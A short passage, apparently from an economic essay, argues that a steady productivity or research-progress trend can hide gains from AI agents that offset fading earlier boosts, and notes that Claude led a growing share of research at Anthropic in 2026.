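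An unchanged growth rate can also hide a gain that has already arrived. Baily and colleagues point out that if the benefits of earlier machine learning are fading, generative AI will have to match them just to keep national productivity growing at its recent rate. Similarly, if reinforcement learning gave a lab's models a boost that is now wearing off, agents might be making up for the lost progress without the index rising any faster than before.

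People could use these possibilities to explain away a flat trend indefinitely, so anyone who predicts a later jump should also look at the work people still have to do. In the example, the jump comes only if agents keep taking over new tasks. At Anthropic, the share of research led by Claude rose quickly between February and August 2026, so agents were probably still taking over new work. But at OpenAI, people continued to set the research priorities.
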